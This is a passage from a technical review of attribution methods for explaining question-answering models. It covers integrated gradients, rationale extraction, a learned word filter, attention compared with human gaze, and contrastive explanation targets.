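Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied the method to questions instead of passages. They explained the model's chosen answer, using an empty question as the baseline and keeping the picture, table or passage unchanged. For questions about pictures, they left out cases where the model gave the same answer to the empty question, since there was little for the scores to explain.

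One of their models answers questions about photographs. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answers "very", but few of the words have high attribution scores. Changing "symmetrical" to "spherical" doesn't change the answer. Across the validation set, the model kept 44% of its accuracy with no question at all, and more than half when the researchers deleted every word except "color". Much of the accuracy it kept with that one word therefore didn't depend on the question.

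They then used the scores to design attacks. Generic words such as "many" and "what" often ranked high, so they put phrases like "in not many words" in front of each question. The model still answered 19% of questions correctly with all three such phrases, down from 61.1%. Three phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", lowered this only to 46.9%. Similar attacks lowered the accuracy of a model that answers questions about tables from 33.5% to 3.3%. The comparison is rough because it used so few hand-written phrases, but the attributions did help predict which human-readable inputs would make the model fail.

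For reading comprehension, Mudrakarta and colleagues used SQuAD, a dataset of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a span of the paragraph. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a sentence that resembles an answer, but doesn't change the right one, could fool SQuAD models. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such attacks on QANet, a model built from convolutions and self-attention. The attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution score in the question, compared with 40% otherwise. For a question about Victoria's rank "in Australia", a sentence about Adelaide ranking seventh in New Zealand didn't fool the model, but the sentence did fool it when it included "Australia".

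This fits the attributions, but a sentence that lacks a word from the question also resembles the question less. A fairer comparison would have used sentences that lack an equally prominent noun with a low attribution score.

### Deleting words until the answer is wrong

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) compared BERT and QANet with two older recurrent models, BiDAF and DCN, in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*. All four were trained on SQuAD. For each passage word, they computed integrated gradients for the predicted answer, with a zero baseline and 50 points. They reduced each word's vector of scores to its Euclidean norm (its length). Then they replaced the highest-scoring word with zeros, then the next, until the model gave a wrong answer. The words replaced by that point are the model's rationale.

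They also collected rationales from people for 500 questions. Two annotators marked the passage words they considered most important for reaching the answer, and were told not to mark only the answer. Pairs of annotators then settled their differences. Precision is the share of the model's rationale that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human rationale that also appears in the model's. Both measures exclude common function words.

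| Model | Share of passage words deleted | Precision / recall with the answer span (%) | Precision / recall without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.072 | 94.9 / 17.45 | 22.8 / 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 0.161 | 85.8 / 19.8 | 29.4 / 8.7 |
| QANet | 0.165 | 83.1 / 19.6 | 28.3 / 8.2 |
| DCN | 0.215 | 65.1 / 26.9 | 22.7 / 14.4 |

These figures don't match those in the rest of the paper. The abstract gives a precision of about 40 to 80% and a recall of 6 to 19%, and the introduction gives BERT a precision of 80% and DCN a recall of 0.18. The discussion describes a drop in precision of roughly 10 to 20% when the answer span is left out, but the drop in the table is between 42 and 72 points. The table's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, match its precision and recall columns to within half a point. The table is therefore probably more reliable, and the text may describe an earlier set of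 results.

Ramnath and colleagues take the small share of deleted words as a sign that the scores pick out the words that matter to the model's answer, and they conclude that all four models are explainable by this definition. They report a variance of 0.03 for BERT, or a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is more than twice the average share. BERT's answer probably changed after a few deletions on most questions and only after a large part of the passage was deleted on the rest.

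But a span model has to select its answer from the passage. In one example, the question is what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, and BERT's rationale consists of the words "Nobel Prize". Once zeros replace those two words, the model has little chance of choosing them, however it used the rest of the sentence. A ranking that put the answer first and every other word in random order would also do well on this test. Ramnath and colleagues recognize this problem, which is why they report the comparison with people both ways, but they don't try such a ranking as a control.

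The difference between the two halves of the table confirms that nearly everything in BERT's rationales that people had also marked was the answer span. But the rationales didn't always include the answer. When the question was what colour pants the Broncos wore, BERT's rationale was "pants" and left out "white".

BERT may rely on the same words as people despite its recall of 5.1%, because the procedure stops at the first wrong answer. If BERT needs "first", "female" and "recipient" as well as "Nobel Prize", deleting "Nobel Prize" ends the run, and the other three words never enter the rationale. People mark everything that leads to the answer, while the procedure deletes only enough words to change it, so recall would be low even for a model that read exactly as people do. The stopping rule may also explain DCN's higher recall. Ramnath and colleagues credit the simple way DCN compares question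 and passage, but DCN also lost three times as large a share of the passage as BERT before it failed, so its rationales were more likely to include words people had marked. Comparing the full ranking with the human marks, as DeYoung and colleagues do for graded scores, would avoid this problem.

### What the norm throws away

Taking the norm has a cost of its own, because a norm is never negative. These are invented scores for three words whose embeddings have only two coordinates:

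| Word | Scores of its coordinates | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps the answer | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| hurts the answer | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.32 |
| has no net effect | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |

The word without any net effect comes first, and the other two tie. Norms also don't add up to the change in the target, so completeness, the property that distinguishes integrated gradients from a plain gradient, is gone. In the deletion test, a high-ranking word that hurt the answer would make the model more secure when it disappeared. (The formula printed in the paper also lacks the factor $x_i - x'_i$, without which completeness fails even before the norm. The algorithm in the group's earlier paper includes it, so this may just be a misprint.)

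*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does give some support for using the norm. It tested attribution methods on text classifiers that had learned simple cues, such as a single word or an ordered pair of words that gives away the label. The way a gradient vector was turned into a single number made a large difference, and integrated gradients could do very poorly. For BERT, the paper recommends the norm of the plain gradient. A norm can evidently find the words that a model uses, but it can't show whether they supported the answer, which is necessary to explain why BERT chose one span over another.

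### Importance layer by layer

The same group had already applied this method to BERT's layers. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) treated everything below a given layer as fixed and computed integrated gradients for the vectors entering that layer. They did this for SQuAD and for DuoRC, a set of questions about film plots, and looked at the five highest-scoring passage words in each layer.

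On SQuAD, words in the predicted answer made up 27% of the five words with the highest attribution in the first layer and 35% in the last. The share that also occur in the question fell from 23% to 12%, and the share close to the answer rose from 9% to 14%. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that early layers relate the question to the passage, and later layers work out the context and refine the answer.

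An attempted reproduction used half as many points along the path and found the same shift from question words to answer words on SQuAD. But the share of words close to the answer rose only from 33% to 34%. On DuoRC, answer words made up 12 to 13% of the top five throughout, compared with 34 to 44% in the original. Part of this gap may be because the two teams prepared DuoRC differently and about 30% of its questions have no answer in the passage. The broad trend on SQuAD seems fairly reliable, but the exact shares do not.

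Ramnath and colleagues were puzzled by how BERT handles questions that ask "how many" or "how much". The share of numbers in a SQuAD passage that ranked among the top five words by attribution rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. In one passage the answer was "eight", but "four" and "second" also scored high in the later layers. BERT still got 87% of these questions exactly right, so it is unclear why it would concentrate on the wrong numbers in its last layers.

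Taking the norm may explain the high scores for rival numbers. The target is the probability of the predicted span, and the softmax makes all spans compete for probability. If "four" is a serious rival, strengthening it lowers the probability of "eight", so its score is large and negative. The norm removes the sign, which makes "four" look just as important as a word that supports "eight". Rival numbers would therefore score high if the model considers and rejects them. Signed scores could have settled whether these numbers count for or against the answer. Also, "eight" is itself a number, so if the count includes it, some of the rise only reflects the growing share of answer words.

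Like attention weights, scores in the later layers belong to a position and only loosely to the word there.

*LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021) applied the 2020 method to a reading task where the model fills a gap in a sentence. The words "senate" and "senators" scored high for the correct answer, "legislative". The paper infers from this heatmap that BERT had learned to recognise abstract words, but a model that only associates "senate" with "legislative" would probably produce much the same heatmap.

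### Points that are not words

All of these studies run the model on inputs that no text could produce. For example, the point halfway between the vector for "envelope" and a vector of zeros is not the vector of any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that a model's gradients at such points may not reflect how it treats real text. They replace the straight line with a path that stays near actual words. Each step picks a neighbouring word from the vocabulary and adjusts its coordinates so that all of them keep moving towards the baseline. This method beat the straight line in eight of the nine combinations of three review datasets and three BERT-family models. With BERT on short film-review sentences, for instance, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a similar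 method, but first spaces its points evenly along the straight line and then looks for words near them.

The baseline may matter more than the path. Sanyal and Ren used BERT's padding token, whose vector has no trained meaning. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) replaced it with the mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a missing word. The straight line then scored higher on comprehensiveness than the path between words in all nine combinations, including 0.345 against 0.287 for BERT on the same sentences. The test masks words, which could favour a mask baseline.

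Enguehard also proposes moving only one word at a time, so that the rest of the sentence stays real, and reports a still better 0.392. By completeness, though, a word's coordinates then add up to

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

which is what leave-one-out ablation computes directly, without any path. Up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking, the method is leave-one-out with a mask token. Its good results are therefore evidence for leave-one-out on short reviews, and when a passage states the answer twice, it again gives both statements zero.

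Computing the sum more accurately made little difference in these experiments. Increasing the number of points from 50 to 250 reduced the completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. So using 50 points is probably not the SQuAD study's main problem. Large language models need more points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen.

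Using more points doesn't help if the path itself is bad. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that with a zero baseline, a language model's gradients are large near the start of the path, where the inputs are least like text, and that these points dominate the sum. In one example, the scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. Most such models can't use a mask baseline, because they predict the next token and never learned a symbol for missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a language model trained with masked tokens throughout. BERT falls between these cases, since its training included the mask token but not passages made up entirely of mask tokens.

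## Attention against a trained word filter on exam questions

Attention weights and integrated gradients are both used to explain a model after training. In *Unsupervised Explanation Generation for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead trained a reading model together with a filter that learns which passage words the model doesn't need, and used the remaining words as the explanation. On exam questions from RACE, people graded these explanations much higher than raw attention, but the grades are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

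### A teacher and a student

The model is ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose 12 layers all use the same parameters. Like BERT on exam questions, it computes each candidate's logit in a separate pass. Cui and colleagues run it twice on every input. In the first run, called the teacher, it processes the passage normally. In the second, called the student, a filter named Recursive Dynamic Gating computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each passage word's vector before every layer. Teacher and student share ALBERT's parameters.

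With $H_{i-1}$ as the vectors that come out of layer $i-1$, and $R_i$ as the gates for layer $i$, the student computes

$$H_i = \mathrm{Transformer}(H_{i-1} * R_i)$$

A gate of 1 leaves a word's vector as it was, and a gate of 0 erases it.

To get the gates, an extra transformer layer with its own parameters first reads the vectors and reduces each one to a single number:

$$R'_i = w^\top \cdot \mathrm{Transformer}(H_{i-1})$$

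A convolution then mixes each word's number with those of its neighbours, using a window of $k = 3$ words on RACE, and the formula adds the word's own number back in:

$$\hat{R}_i = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{conv}(R'_i, k) + R'_i\big)$$

GELU is a standard activation function, whose output Cui and colleagues clip to the range from 0 to 1. Erasing words abruptly would disrupt the model, so the next step blends the result with the previous layer's gates:

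$$\tilde{R}_i = \gamma^i R_{i-1} + (1 - \gamma^i)\hat{R}_i$$

On RACE, $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose the gates start at 1 and the filter rejects a word completely at every layer. The word's gate is then 0.90 at the first layer, 0.73 at the second, 0.35 at the fourth and practically 0 at the twelfth. (On two smaller datasets, a version with 1 in place of $R_{i-1}$ worked better.)

The last step protects the question and the candidate from the filter:

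$$R_i = \tilde{R}_i * I * (1 - T) + T$$

Here $T$ is 1 for question and candidate tokens and 0 for the rest, and $I$ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding.

### What the training rewards

The training loss has three parts, which Cui and colleagues simply add up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \mathcal{L}_{kd} + \mathcal{L}_{cos}$$

The first is the usual loss for answering questions, applied to both runs. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give the correct candidate, then over $N$ questions

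$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\log p_T + \log p_S\big)$$

The second pulls the student's logits $z_S$ towards the teacher's logits $z_T$, with both divided by a constant $\tau = 8$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kd} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{z_T}{\tau} - \frac{z_S}{\tau}\right)^2$$

With only these two, the student would do best by leaving every gate open and copying the teacher. The third part therefore penalises gates that resemble a row of ones. It is the cosine similarity between the input mask and the gates of the last layer, $R_L$:

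$$\mathcal{L}_{cos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos(I, R_L)$$

Cui and colleagues describe this as a reward for using less of the passage, but the cosine depends more on how unequal the gates are than on how low they are. For a passage of 300 tokens, with 30 more for the question and the candidate, halving every passage gate lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.97. Closing half of the passage gates completely and leaving the others open lowers it to 0.74. The reward therefore favors a student that closes the gates on some words over one that partly lowers them all, which suits a filter meant to produce highlights.

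When Cui and colleagues removed the third part, most gates went to 1 and the highlights became useless. Average accuracy over ten runs barely changed, falling from 70.3% to 70.2%, so the model can evidently answer well without a selective filter. Training the student alongside the teacher helped a little, since ALBERT on its own averaged 69.1%.

In the best runs, the teacher answered 71.4% of the test questions correctly and the student 66.8%. Cui and colleagues therefore take the answer from the teacher and the explanation from the student.

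### Two highlights of the same passage

They produced both explanations for the ground-truth candidate, from the run in which the model reads the passage with that candidate. For the filter, a word's score is its gate at the last layer. For attention, it is the average weight the word receives, over all heads and all positions in the input:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{HL}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

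where $H$ is the number of heads and $L$ the length of the input. For each method, they then showed the ten highest-scoring passage words, together with the two words on either side of each.

One passage is a simple text about water. It begins "water is very important to living things" and ends by saying that you can't see or feel water vapour (the passage says "liquid", apparently by mistake). The first question asks where we can find water, and the right answer is almost everywhere. The filter highlights "rivers and lakes. water is found almost everywhere", which is close to a perfect answer. Attention highlights the opening sentence, fragments about there being no life without water, the last words, "feel it", and "is needed everywhere", which comes from a sentence about who needs water.

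The second question is what clouds are made of. The filter now selects the sentences about "very small drops of water" and snow. Attention again highlights the opening sentence and "feel it", with different fragments in between. Cui and colleagues consistently found that averaged attention favours the beginning and end of a passage, next to the special tokens.

The formula helps explain why averaged attention changes so little between questions. In an input with 300 passage tokens and 30 others, passage tokens make up about 91% of the positions in the average. The score therefore mostly measures how much passage tokens attend to each other, and the rows for the question and the classification token contribute little.

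### What the graders measured

Cui and colleagues randomly chose 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. The graders read each question and its candidate answers, then the two explanations, and could look at the passage if an explanation was unreadable.

| Grade | Meaning, in short | Attention | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | sufficient, hardly anything redundant | 1% | 46% |
| 4 | sufficient, some redundant text | 17% | 34% |
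| 3 | almost sufficient, needs the passage | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | a few clues, mostly redundant text | 29% | 8% |
| 1 | uninformative or unreadable | 32% | 2% |
| Mean | | 2.26 | 4.14 |

Graders rated 80% of the filter's explanations acceptable or better, compared with 18% for attention, and chance is not a plausible reason for a gap that large. The paper doesn't report how many people graded the explanations or how well they agreed, but only very unusual graders could reverse this result.

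However, the display favoured the filter somewhat. Ten scattered words with two neighbours on each side cover up to 50 words, while ten adjacent ones cover only 14. The filter's convolution pushes neighbouring words towards similar gates, so its top words tend to be adjacent. On a question about who uses the internet more, its whole explanation is ", 60 percent of women are online, compared with 50 percent of men", which is 14 tokens including the commas. The attention weights had no such smoothing, and the grading scale marks down explanations that contain redundant text or are hard to read. Smoothing would have made attention's highlights tidier, but the opening sentence about living things would still have been irrelevant to clouds.

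More fundamentally, the graders judged whether the highlighted words support the right answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that measures whether an explanation is plausible, and the result would be the same if the model had guessed. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExpMRC*, a later benchmark for explanations of reading models, acknowledge that a text explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. One of their baselines takes the model's answer, ignores everything inside the model, and returns the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question and that answer. On exam questions similar to RACE, this sentence matched the evidence people had marked with an F1 of 41.8, compared with 43.5 for a BERT model trained to find evidence. People scored 90.5, so word matching is far from good, but a method that uses no information about the model's reasons can still find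 some convincing evidence. It would find sentences like "Water is found almost everywhere". Including this baseline in the grading study would have shown how much of the filter's 4.14 can be achieved by matching words alone.

Short highlights also suit some exam questions better than others. For *PALRACE*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked at least 26 readers per passage to mark up to five words that mattered for a RACE question. At least a week later, readers answered from the marked words alone, with every letter of the other words replaced by a "z". On questions about facts in the passage, they got 79.0% right, compared with 78.7% for readers of the whole passage. On questions about the author's purpose, they got 65.0%, compared with 78.8%. A model that correctly answers a question about purpose or the best title may have used the whole text, and an accurate highlight would then be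 long and lose marks for redundancy.

### Whether the filter explains the model

The answer comes from the teacher, which reads every word at full strength and may rely on words that the student has filtered out. Sharing parameters and matching logits probably make the two runs similar, but the accuracies show that they sometimes give different answers. The teacher is right on 71.4% of the questions and the student on 66.8%, so at least 6% of the teacher's correct answers come with an explanation from a student that got the question wrong.

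The gates don't fully explain the student's behavior either. A rejected word still enters the first layer at 90% of its strength and the second at 73%, so other positions can absorb its information. By the last layer, a word's gate can be closed while its information remains in the vectors of words whose gates are open. Attention weights in later layers have the same problem, and the gradual blending that makes the filter trainable worsens it.

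One could easily test both doubts by applying DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to the teacher, using the highlighted words. Cui and colleagues report no such test.

They do report results for 100 hand-selected questions that the model got wrong. They again produced explanations for the correct candidate and counted how many were reasonable: 18% for attention and 56% for the filter. They conclude that the filter's explanations are better tied to the correct answer, which is true, but the model had rejected that answer. Suppose the model chose B for the question about Alice's letter, that she couldn't afford the postage. The filter, run on the correct answer, D, might still highlight the cross and the circle, which would tell us nothing about why the model chose B. In more than half of these cases, the filter found good evidence for an answer despite the model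 rejecting it, so finding good evidence for an answer the model accepted is less reassuring.

The filter also can't explain why an existing model chose B, whereas gradients and ablation work on that model as it is. The filter learns its gates during training and changes the shared parameters, so it explains the new model that results. *Teaching Machines to Read, Answer and Explain* (2022), the journal version of the study, accordingly calls the framework "self-explainable".

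### Which attention weights matter to a reading model

Averaging every head and position is about the crudest way to use attention, so the low grades don't establish what attention weights contain. Cui and colleagues also examined all 144 heads of their model separately, and found none that gave good explanations across different questions. Cui later led a more systematic study, *Multilingual multi-aspect explainability analyses on machine reading comprehension models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It divided attention into four zones, according to whether the attending and attended words belong to the question or the passage, and switched off one zone at a time in BERT models that answer SQuAD questions by marking a span of the passage. With no zone switched off, a model marked exactly the right span 80.7% of the time.

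| Attention from → to | Trained without the zone | Zone removed after training | Ten largest weights removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| question → question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 65.3 |
| question → passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| passage → question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 45.8 |
| passage → passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 78.4 |

The collapse in the third row is unsurprising, because a span model picks its answer by comparing the final vectors at the passage positions, and without this zone those positions can't read the question directly. Cui and colleagues give a related reason, that passages are long and so most positions lose contact with the question.

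The second row matters more for heatmaps, because the natural way to draw one from attention weights seems to be to show which passage words the question attends to. The model can do without these weights more easily than those in any other zone. Removing all of them lowers its score by about three points.

The study also tested whether larger weights matter more within a zone by removing only the largest weight, then only the second largest, and so on down to the tenth. If size reflects importance, the model's score should improve with each step. The correlation between score and rank was 0.77 for passage-to-question attention and 0.53 within the passage. From question to passage it was only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.44 over five training runs, so a weight's size there is barely related to its importance. On a Chinese dataset, the correlations were similar for attention between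 passage and question, but only 0.29 within the passage. Cui and colleagues conclude that attention is a "conditional explanation", informative in some zones and not in others.

The weights in the most informative zone fall on words of the question, but one could instead score each passage word by how strongly it attends to the question. A small example in the study suggests this might work. In its passage, a red book lies on the desk and a green pen on the chair, and the question asks where the pen is. In the last layer, "where" attends to both "on the desk" and "on the chair", so its weights don't identify the answer. In the other direction, "on the chair" attends to "where". But the example uses four heads selected by hand from that layer, and the study notes that removing the last layer's attention hardly affects accuracy. It also found that the same head number behaves differently from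 one layer to the next, so there is no fixed set of heads to recommend.

These results apply only partly to RACE, because a multiple-choice model predicts its answer from the classification token instead of the passage positions. They still give another reason to doubt the averaged attention that people graded poorly. Most of that average is attention within the passage, where removing the ten largest of many thousands of weights lowered a SQuAD model's score by only 2.3 points. In ALBERT, the model used in the grading study, the importance of attention was also spread quite evenly over heads and layers, which may be why no single head stood out.

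### Attention and the eyes of human readers

A fairer test of attention on RACE would use the classification token's own weights and let some heads count more than others. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did both in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, though they wanted to explain people rather than models. In their main experiment, Chinese students with good English read a RACE question and then its passage while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each word. The experiment used 800 questions, with 25 readers for each. For BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, the researchers ran the model with the correct answer option and took the weights from the classification token to each passage word. Each word had 144 weights, one per head, and a linear regression combined them to predict its reading time.

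On passages that the regression had not seen, predicted and actual reading times correlated at about 0.5, even for models trained only to predict words from context. Training on RACE raised the correlation further for questions about details, but not for questions about the passage as a whole. With a plain average of the 144 weights, the correlation dropped to 0.3, so averaging discards much of the information in the heads. The regression had a large advantage because it used reading times to learn how much weight to give each head. Someone who wants to explain a model's answer has no such data, and no reason to think that the heads that predict eye movements are the ones that determine the answer.

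A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in reading times, and some of that variation has little to do with understanding. Even networks with random parameters reached a correlation of 0.3. One likely reason is that these models split long words into several tokens, and the researchers add up the tokens' weights. Long words therefore score high in any network, and people also look at them longer. To account for this, Zou and colleagues removed the effects of word length, word frequency, predictability and position on the screen, along with the relevance marks from *PALRACE*. The attention heads still predicted the remaining variation, with a correlation of about 0.2.

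Their most useful result for explaining answers is that attention in the deep layers followed the words that people had marked as relevant to the question, but only in models trained on RACE. In the early layers, attention followed basic features of the words, whether or not the model had learned to answer questions. A heatmap of the classification token's weights in the deep layers would therefore have been a much stronger baseline for the filter than the average that the graders saw.

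Other comparisons with human readers have had different results, and a 2025 review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, describes the findings as diverse. For *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), Sood, Tannert and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they answered multiple-choice questions about film plots. Older recurrent models did better on the plots where their attention was more like people's (a rank correlation of −0.73 between correct answers and distance from human attention). For XLNet, a transformer that was more accurate overall, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant, and its attention was less human-like than the recurrent models'. The lack of a significant correlation may mean little, because XLNet got nearly all of the 32 plots right, leaving almost no errors to compare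 with its attention. The researchers also used attention from only its last layer.

A close match with human readers doesn't make attention faithful. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tested the two properties separately in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, using sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. BERT's last-layer attention, averaged across heads, correlated weakly or not at all with people's reading times. Attention flow, which traces how much attention can pass from a word up through all the layers, correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. They then fed words to a trained BERT classifier one at a time, most important first, and measured how quickly it became confident of the right label. Relevance scores from two small, separately trained networks identified the words BERT needed better than BERT's own attention flow did.

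## Explaining the correct answer, the chosen answer, or the difference between them

In the RACE grading, Cui and colleagues computed every explanation for the correct candidate, even on questions where the model had chosen another one. A different explanation target could have changed the highlighted words. A multiple-choice question offers at least four targets:

- the logit of the correct candidate
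- the log-probability of the correct candidate
- the logit of the candidate the model chose
- the gap between two candidates' logits

### Support that doesn't separate the candidates

Only the differences between logits affect the answer. If a word raised all four logits by 5, the softmax probabilities would not change, but an explanation of D's logit would still give the word a score of 5.

One RACE question about the passage on water asks where water can be found. The right answer is D, "water can be found almost everywhere", and one distractor is A, "we can find water when it turns into vapor". The table shows, with invented numbers, how much each answer's logit, and the gap between the two, would fall if a word were removed from the passage.

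| Deleted word | Fall in D's logit | Fall in A's logit | Fall in the gap (D minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| vapour | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

"Water" supports D, and an explanation of D's logit gives it two-thirds of the score of "everywhere". But "water" supports A just as much, so it doesn't help explain why the model chose D over A. "Vapour" has no effect on D's logit, but it moves the model from D towards A more than either of the other words does.

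A word's score for the gap also doesn't show which answer's logit the word changed. A word could score 0.7 by raising D's logit by 0.7, or by lowering A's by 0.7 and leaving D's unchanged. Showing the word's scores for both answers next to the gap removes the ambiguity. This takes no extra computation with leave-one-out ablation, signed gradients or integrated gradients, because the score for the gap is D's score minus A's. The subtraction doesn't work once each word's vector of scores has been reduced to its norm, as in the SQuAD study of rationales.

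The result also depends on which rival is used. The words that favour D over B, "water is only in seas and rivers", may be quite different from those that favour D over A. The runner-up is usually the most informative rival when the model answered correctly, but if it answered wrongly, one normally wants to compare its choice with the correct candidate.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted this idea to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of next tokens. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but suits "crying" equally well. An explanation of the difference between "barking" and "crying" shows that "dog" favours "barking", while "stop" favours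 it when the alternative is "walking".

They made contrastive versions of three methods: the norm of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding, and erasure. For a predicted token $t$, a rival $f$ and a word $i$, the erasure score is

$$\big(q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with word $i$ set to zero. The last column of the table above follows the same formula.

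Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A grammatical rule identifies the word that decides between them, here "Katherine". Across 12 types of sentence pair and two language models, the contrastive versions generally matched the rule better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The improvement tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for long passages, but the test sentences were short, and a model could pick the right pronoun without relying on the word the rule identifies.

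Contrastive explanations also significantly improved people's guesses about which of two words the model had preferred. But the participants saw an explanation computed for the word they had to guess, so the colours may have given them a clue. Yin and Neubig thought this risk was small for scores on input words.

### The log-probability compares all the candidates

The log-probability of a candidate $c$ depends on every logit:

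$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Let $\nabla$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding of a passage word that all the candidates share. Differentiating the last term gives the average of the candidates' gradients, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j} \nabla z_j}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

A word therefore supports $c$ in this sense only if it raises $c$'s logit by more than it raises the average. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is equivalent to

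$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \, (\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j)$$

which is a sum of contrastive explanations, one for each rival, weighted by the rival's probability. The weights add up to $1 - p_c$, so the gradient fades to zero as the model becomes certain of $c$.

Suppose only D and A are serious candidates, and D leads by 1, so that its probability is 0.73. Deleting "everywhere" cuts the lead by 0.7, to 0.3, and lowers $\log p_D$ by 0.24. If D had led by 6, with a probability of 0.998, the same 0.7 cut would have lowered $\log p_D$ by only 0.0025.

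When only two answers are serious candidates, the model's confidence shrinks the gradient for every word by the same factor, so the ranking of the words stays the same. But averaging the scores over many questions gives the most weight to those on which the model was unsure. Integrated gradients should be less affected, because its path also passes through inputs where the model is less certain.

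The usual set-up for BERT also makes it easy to compute the wrong gradient. BERT reads the passage once for each candidate, so there are four copies of every passage word, and the formula adds the gradients from all four. The gradient from D's copy alone is $(1 - p_D)\nabla z_D$, which is the gradient of D's logit made smaller, so "water" would again look important.

### Attention weights have no target

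When BERT reads one candidate at a time, its attention weights on the passage can differ between D and A because the candidate is part of the input. But subtracting A's heatmap from D's would not give a contrastive explanation, because a larger weight on "everywhere" could have raised or lowered D's logit.

When all four options are in one prompt, the forward pass produces a single set of attention weights, so there are no separate weights per option to compare by subtraction. A gradient, however, can start from any of the four letters' logits after that same pass. Attention can still contribute to a contrastive explanation if one combines it with an outside target, such as the gap between the logits for D and A. For example, one can multiply each weight by the gradient of that gap with respect to the weight, which adapts the product that Serrano and Smith used for ranking. One can also use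 a logit gap to choose which heads to examine.

### The option's letter or its text

With a language model, one also has to decide what represents a candidate answer. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until one specifies the score, the output it belongs to, how the model generates its output, what stays fixed, and which parts of the input can receive credit.

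The last two matter when the target is the text of an option. By the time the model scores "everywhere" at the end of D, it has already processed "water can be found almost", which makes "everywhere" much more likely. If those words can receive credit, the passage will receive less. Nguyen measured this effect on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer tokens already generated received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. These scores correctly describe how the model predicted the next token, but Nguyen objects to inferring from them that the prompt mattered little, which he calls the self-attribution fallacy.

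To explain a whole option in terms of the passage, one can add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens and attribute the total to passage words only, leaving the option's text unchanged in the model's input. Any test of the attribution scores should likewise delete only passage words and rescore the same option, rather than let the model write a new answer.

A letter is simpler because it is usually one token. Subtracting the logit of "A" from that of "D" also cancels anything that makes the model more likely to answer with a letter at all. The difference still reflects any preference for a particular letter or position, as well as the step of matching the chosen option to its letter. To reduce these effects, one could shuffle the options, recompute the scores for the same two option texts, and average them. If a passage word scores high in only one order, its score probably reflects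 the layout of the options more than the content of the passage.

In general, the attribution target should be the score that decided the model's answer. If the evaluator chose the answer by comparing the scores of the option letters, an attribution for the options' full text explains a different prediction, which may favour a different option. If the evaluator compared full texts, the target should include any correction for length, because it can change which option scores highest.

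### What the correct candidate can explain

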